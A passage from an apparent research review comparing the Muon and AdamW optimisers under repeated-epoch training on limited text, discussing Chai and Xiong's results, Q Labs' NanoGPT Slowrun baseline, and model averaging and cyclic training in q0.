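Muon's lead shrank with each doubling of the number of epochs, and Muon fell clearly behind only at 32 epochs. Every run had the same length, so longer training alone doesn't explain this. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) found that in one-pass training, AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many tokens as Muon across most training lengths, and Muon's advantage did not steadily decline.

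The pattern suggests that repetition degrades Muon's results more, but it doesn't establish that Muon's solutions generalise worse. Chai and Xiong ran each combination once and treat differences below 0.002 as unresolved, which makes the lead at 16 epochs marginal. The deficit at 32 epochs is much larger, but they didn't measure how much runs this overfitted vary between seeds.

Another concern is that Chai and Xiong describe learning-rate tests for Muon in related experiments but none for AdamW, although the two optimisers can need quite different settings. In fine-tuning experiments, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that Muon's best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's and that Muon's loss rose steeply at higher rates. When each optimiser was tuned separately, Muon matched or slightly beat AdamW on every dataset and reached flatter minima.

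Once overfitting has begun, the fixed training length also favours the slower optimiser, because the faster one passes its best stopping point sooner and then has more time to overfit. With only 100 million unique tokens, a developer would normally stop well before 32 epochs or add regularisation. The comparison doesn't include shorter runs on the same tokens, so it can't show which optimiser would have had the lower loss at its own best stopping time. It also doesn't compare the two at equal training loss.

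### The Slowrun comparison

Q Labs reached the opposite ranking with the same amount of unique text. Its *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open competition to reach the lowest validation loss using 100 million tokens of web text. To build the starting point, Q Labs compared four optimisers over several epochs and reports that Muon outperformed AdamW, SOAP and MAGMA.

Q Labs lists this comparison as its first step, before it enlarged the model and added heavy regularisation. It kept Muon for the final baseline, which had 2.7 billion parameters, a weight decay of 1.6 and dropout of 0.1, but the comparison doesn't show that Muon remains best under those settings.

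The Slowrun result seems to conflict with Chai and Xiong's result at 32 epochs, but they could both be correct if Q Labs stopped its runs before severe overfitting. The Slowrun result shows that Muon can be a good choice when text is scarce. However, Q Labs doesn't give the other optimisers' losses, the number of epochs in the comparison or how it tuned each method, so we can't determine how much better Muon was or why.

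The first improvement, shuffling the data at every epoch, lowered the baseline's loss from 3.402 to 3.376. The later steps support Kim and colleagues' findings on regularisation. Q Labs found that, without suitable regularisation, a model with 1.4 billion parameters beat one with 2.7 billion. Heavy weight decay reversed that ranking, and dropout improved the result further.

### Combining several solutions

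Developers with enough compute can train several models and average their predictions, instead of searching for an optimiser that finds one good solution. Kim and colleagues estimated that a single, well-regularised model trained on their 200 million tokens could reach a loss of 3.43 at best, however large it was. Averaging the predictions of just three models with 300 million parameters each did better. They estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as more such models were averaged, and 3.17 if the models also grew without limit.

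The averaged models have the same architecture, data and optimiser, and differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Averaging helps because they make different errors. Implicit regularisation may lead each run to a fairly good solution, but it doesn't remove the differences between their errors.

In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) extended this idea on the Slowrun's 100 million tokens. They trained a heavily regularised model with 1.8 billion parameters in cycles of two epochs. Each cycle began with a high learning rate, to move the weights away from their previous solution, and ended with a low one, to settle into a new solution. They saved a copy of the model after every cycle and trained most copies to imitate the previous copy's predictions.

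After a total of 256 epochs, the combined models reached a loss of 3.003. Eight independently trained models with the same total reached 3.048. With 960 epochs, the combined models' loss fell to 2.987. Mandal and colleagues estimate that the baseline from Nanochat, the earlier project on which the competition's code builds, would have needed about 12.9 times as much text to reach this loss. They chose the weight of each copy using held-out text, and some copies that predicted less well on their own received large weights because they complemented the others.
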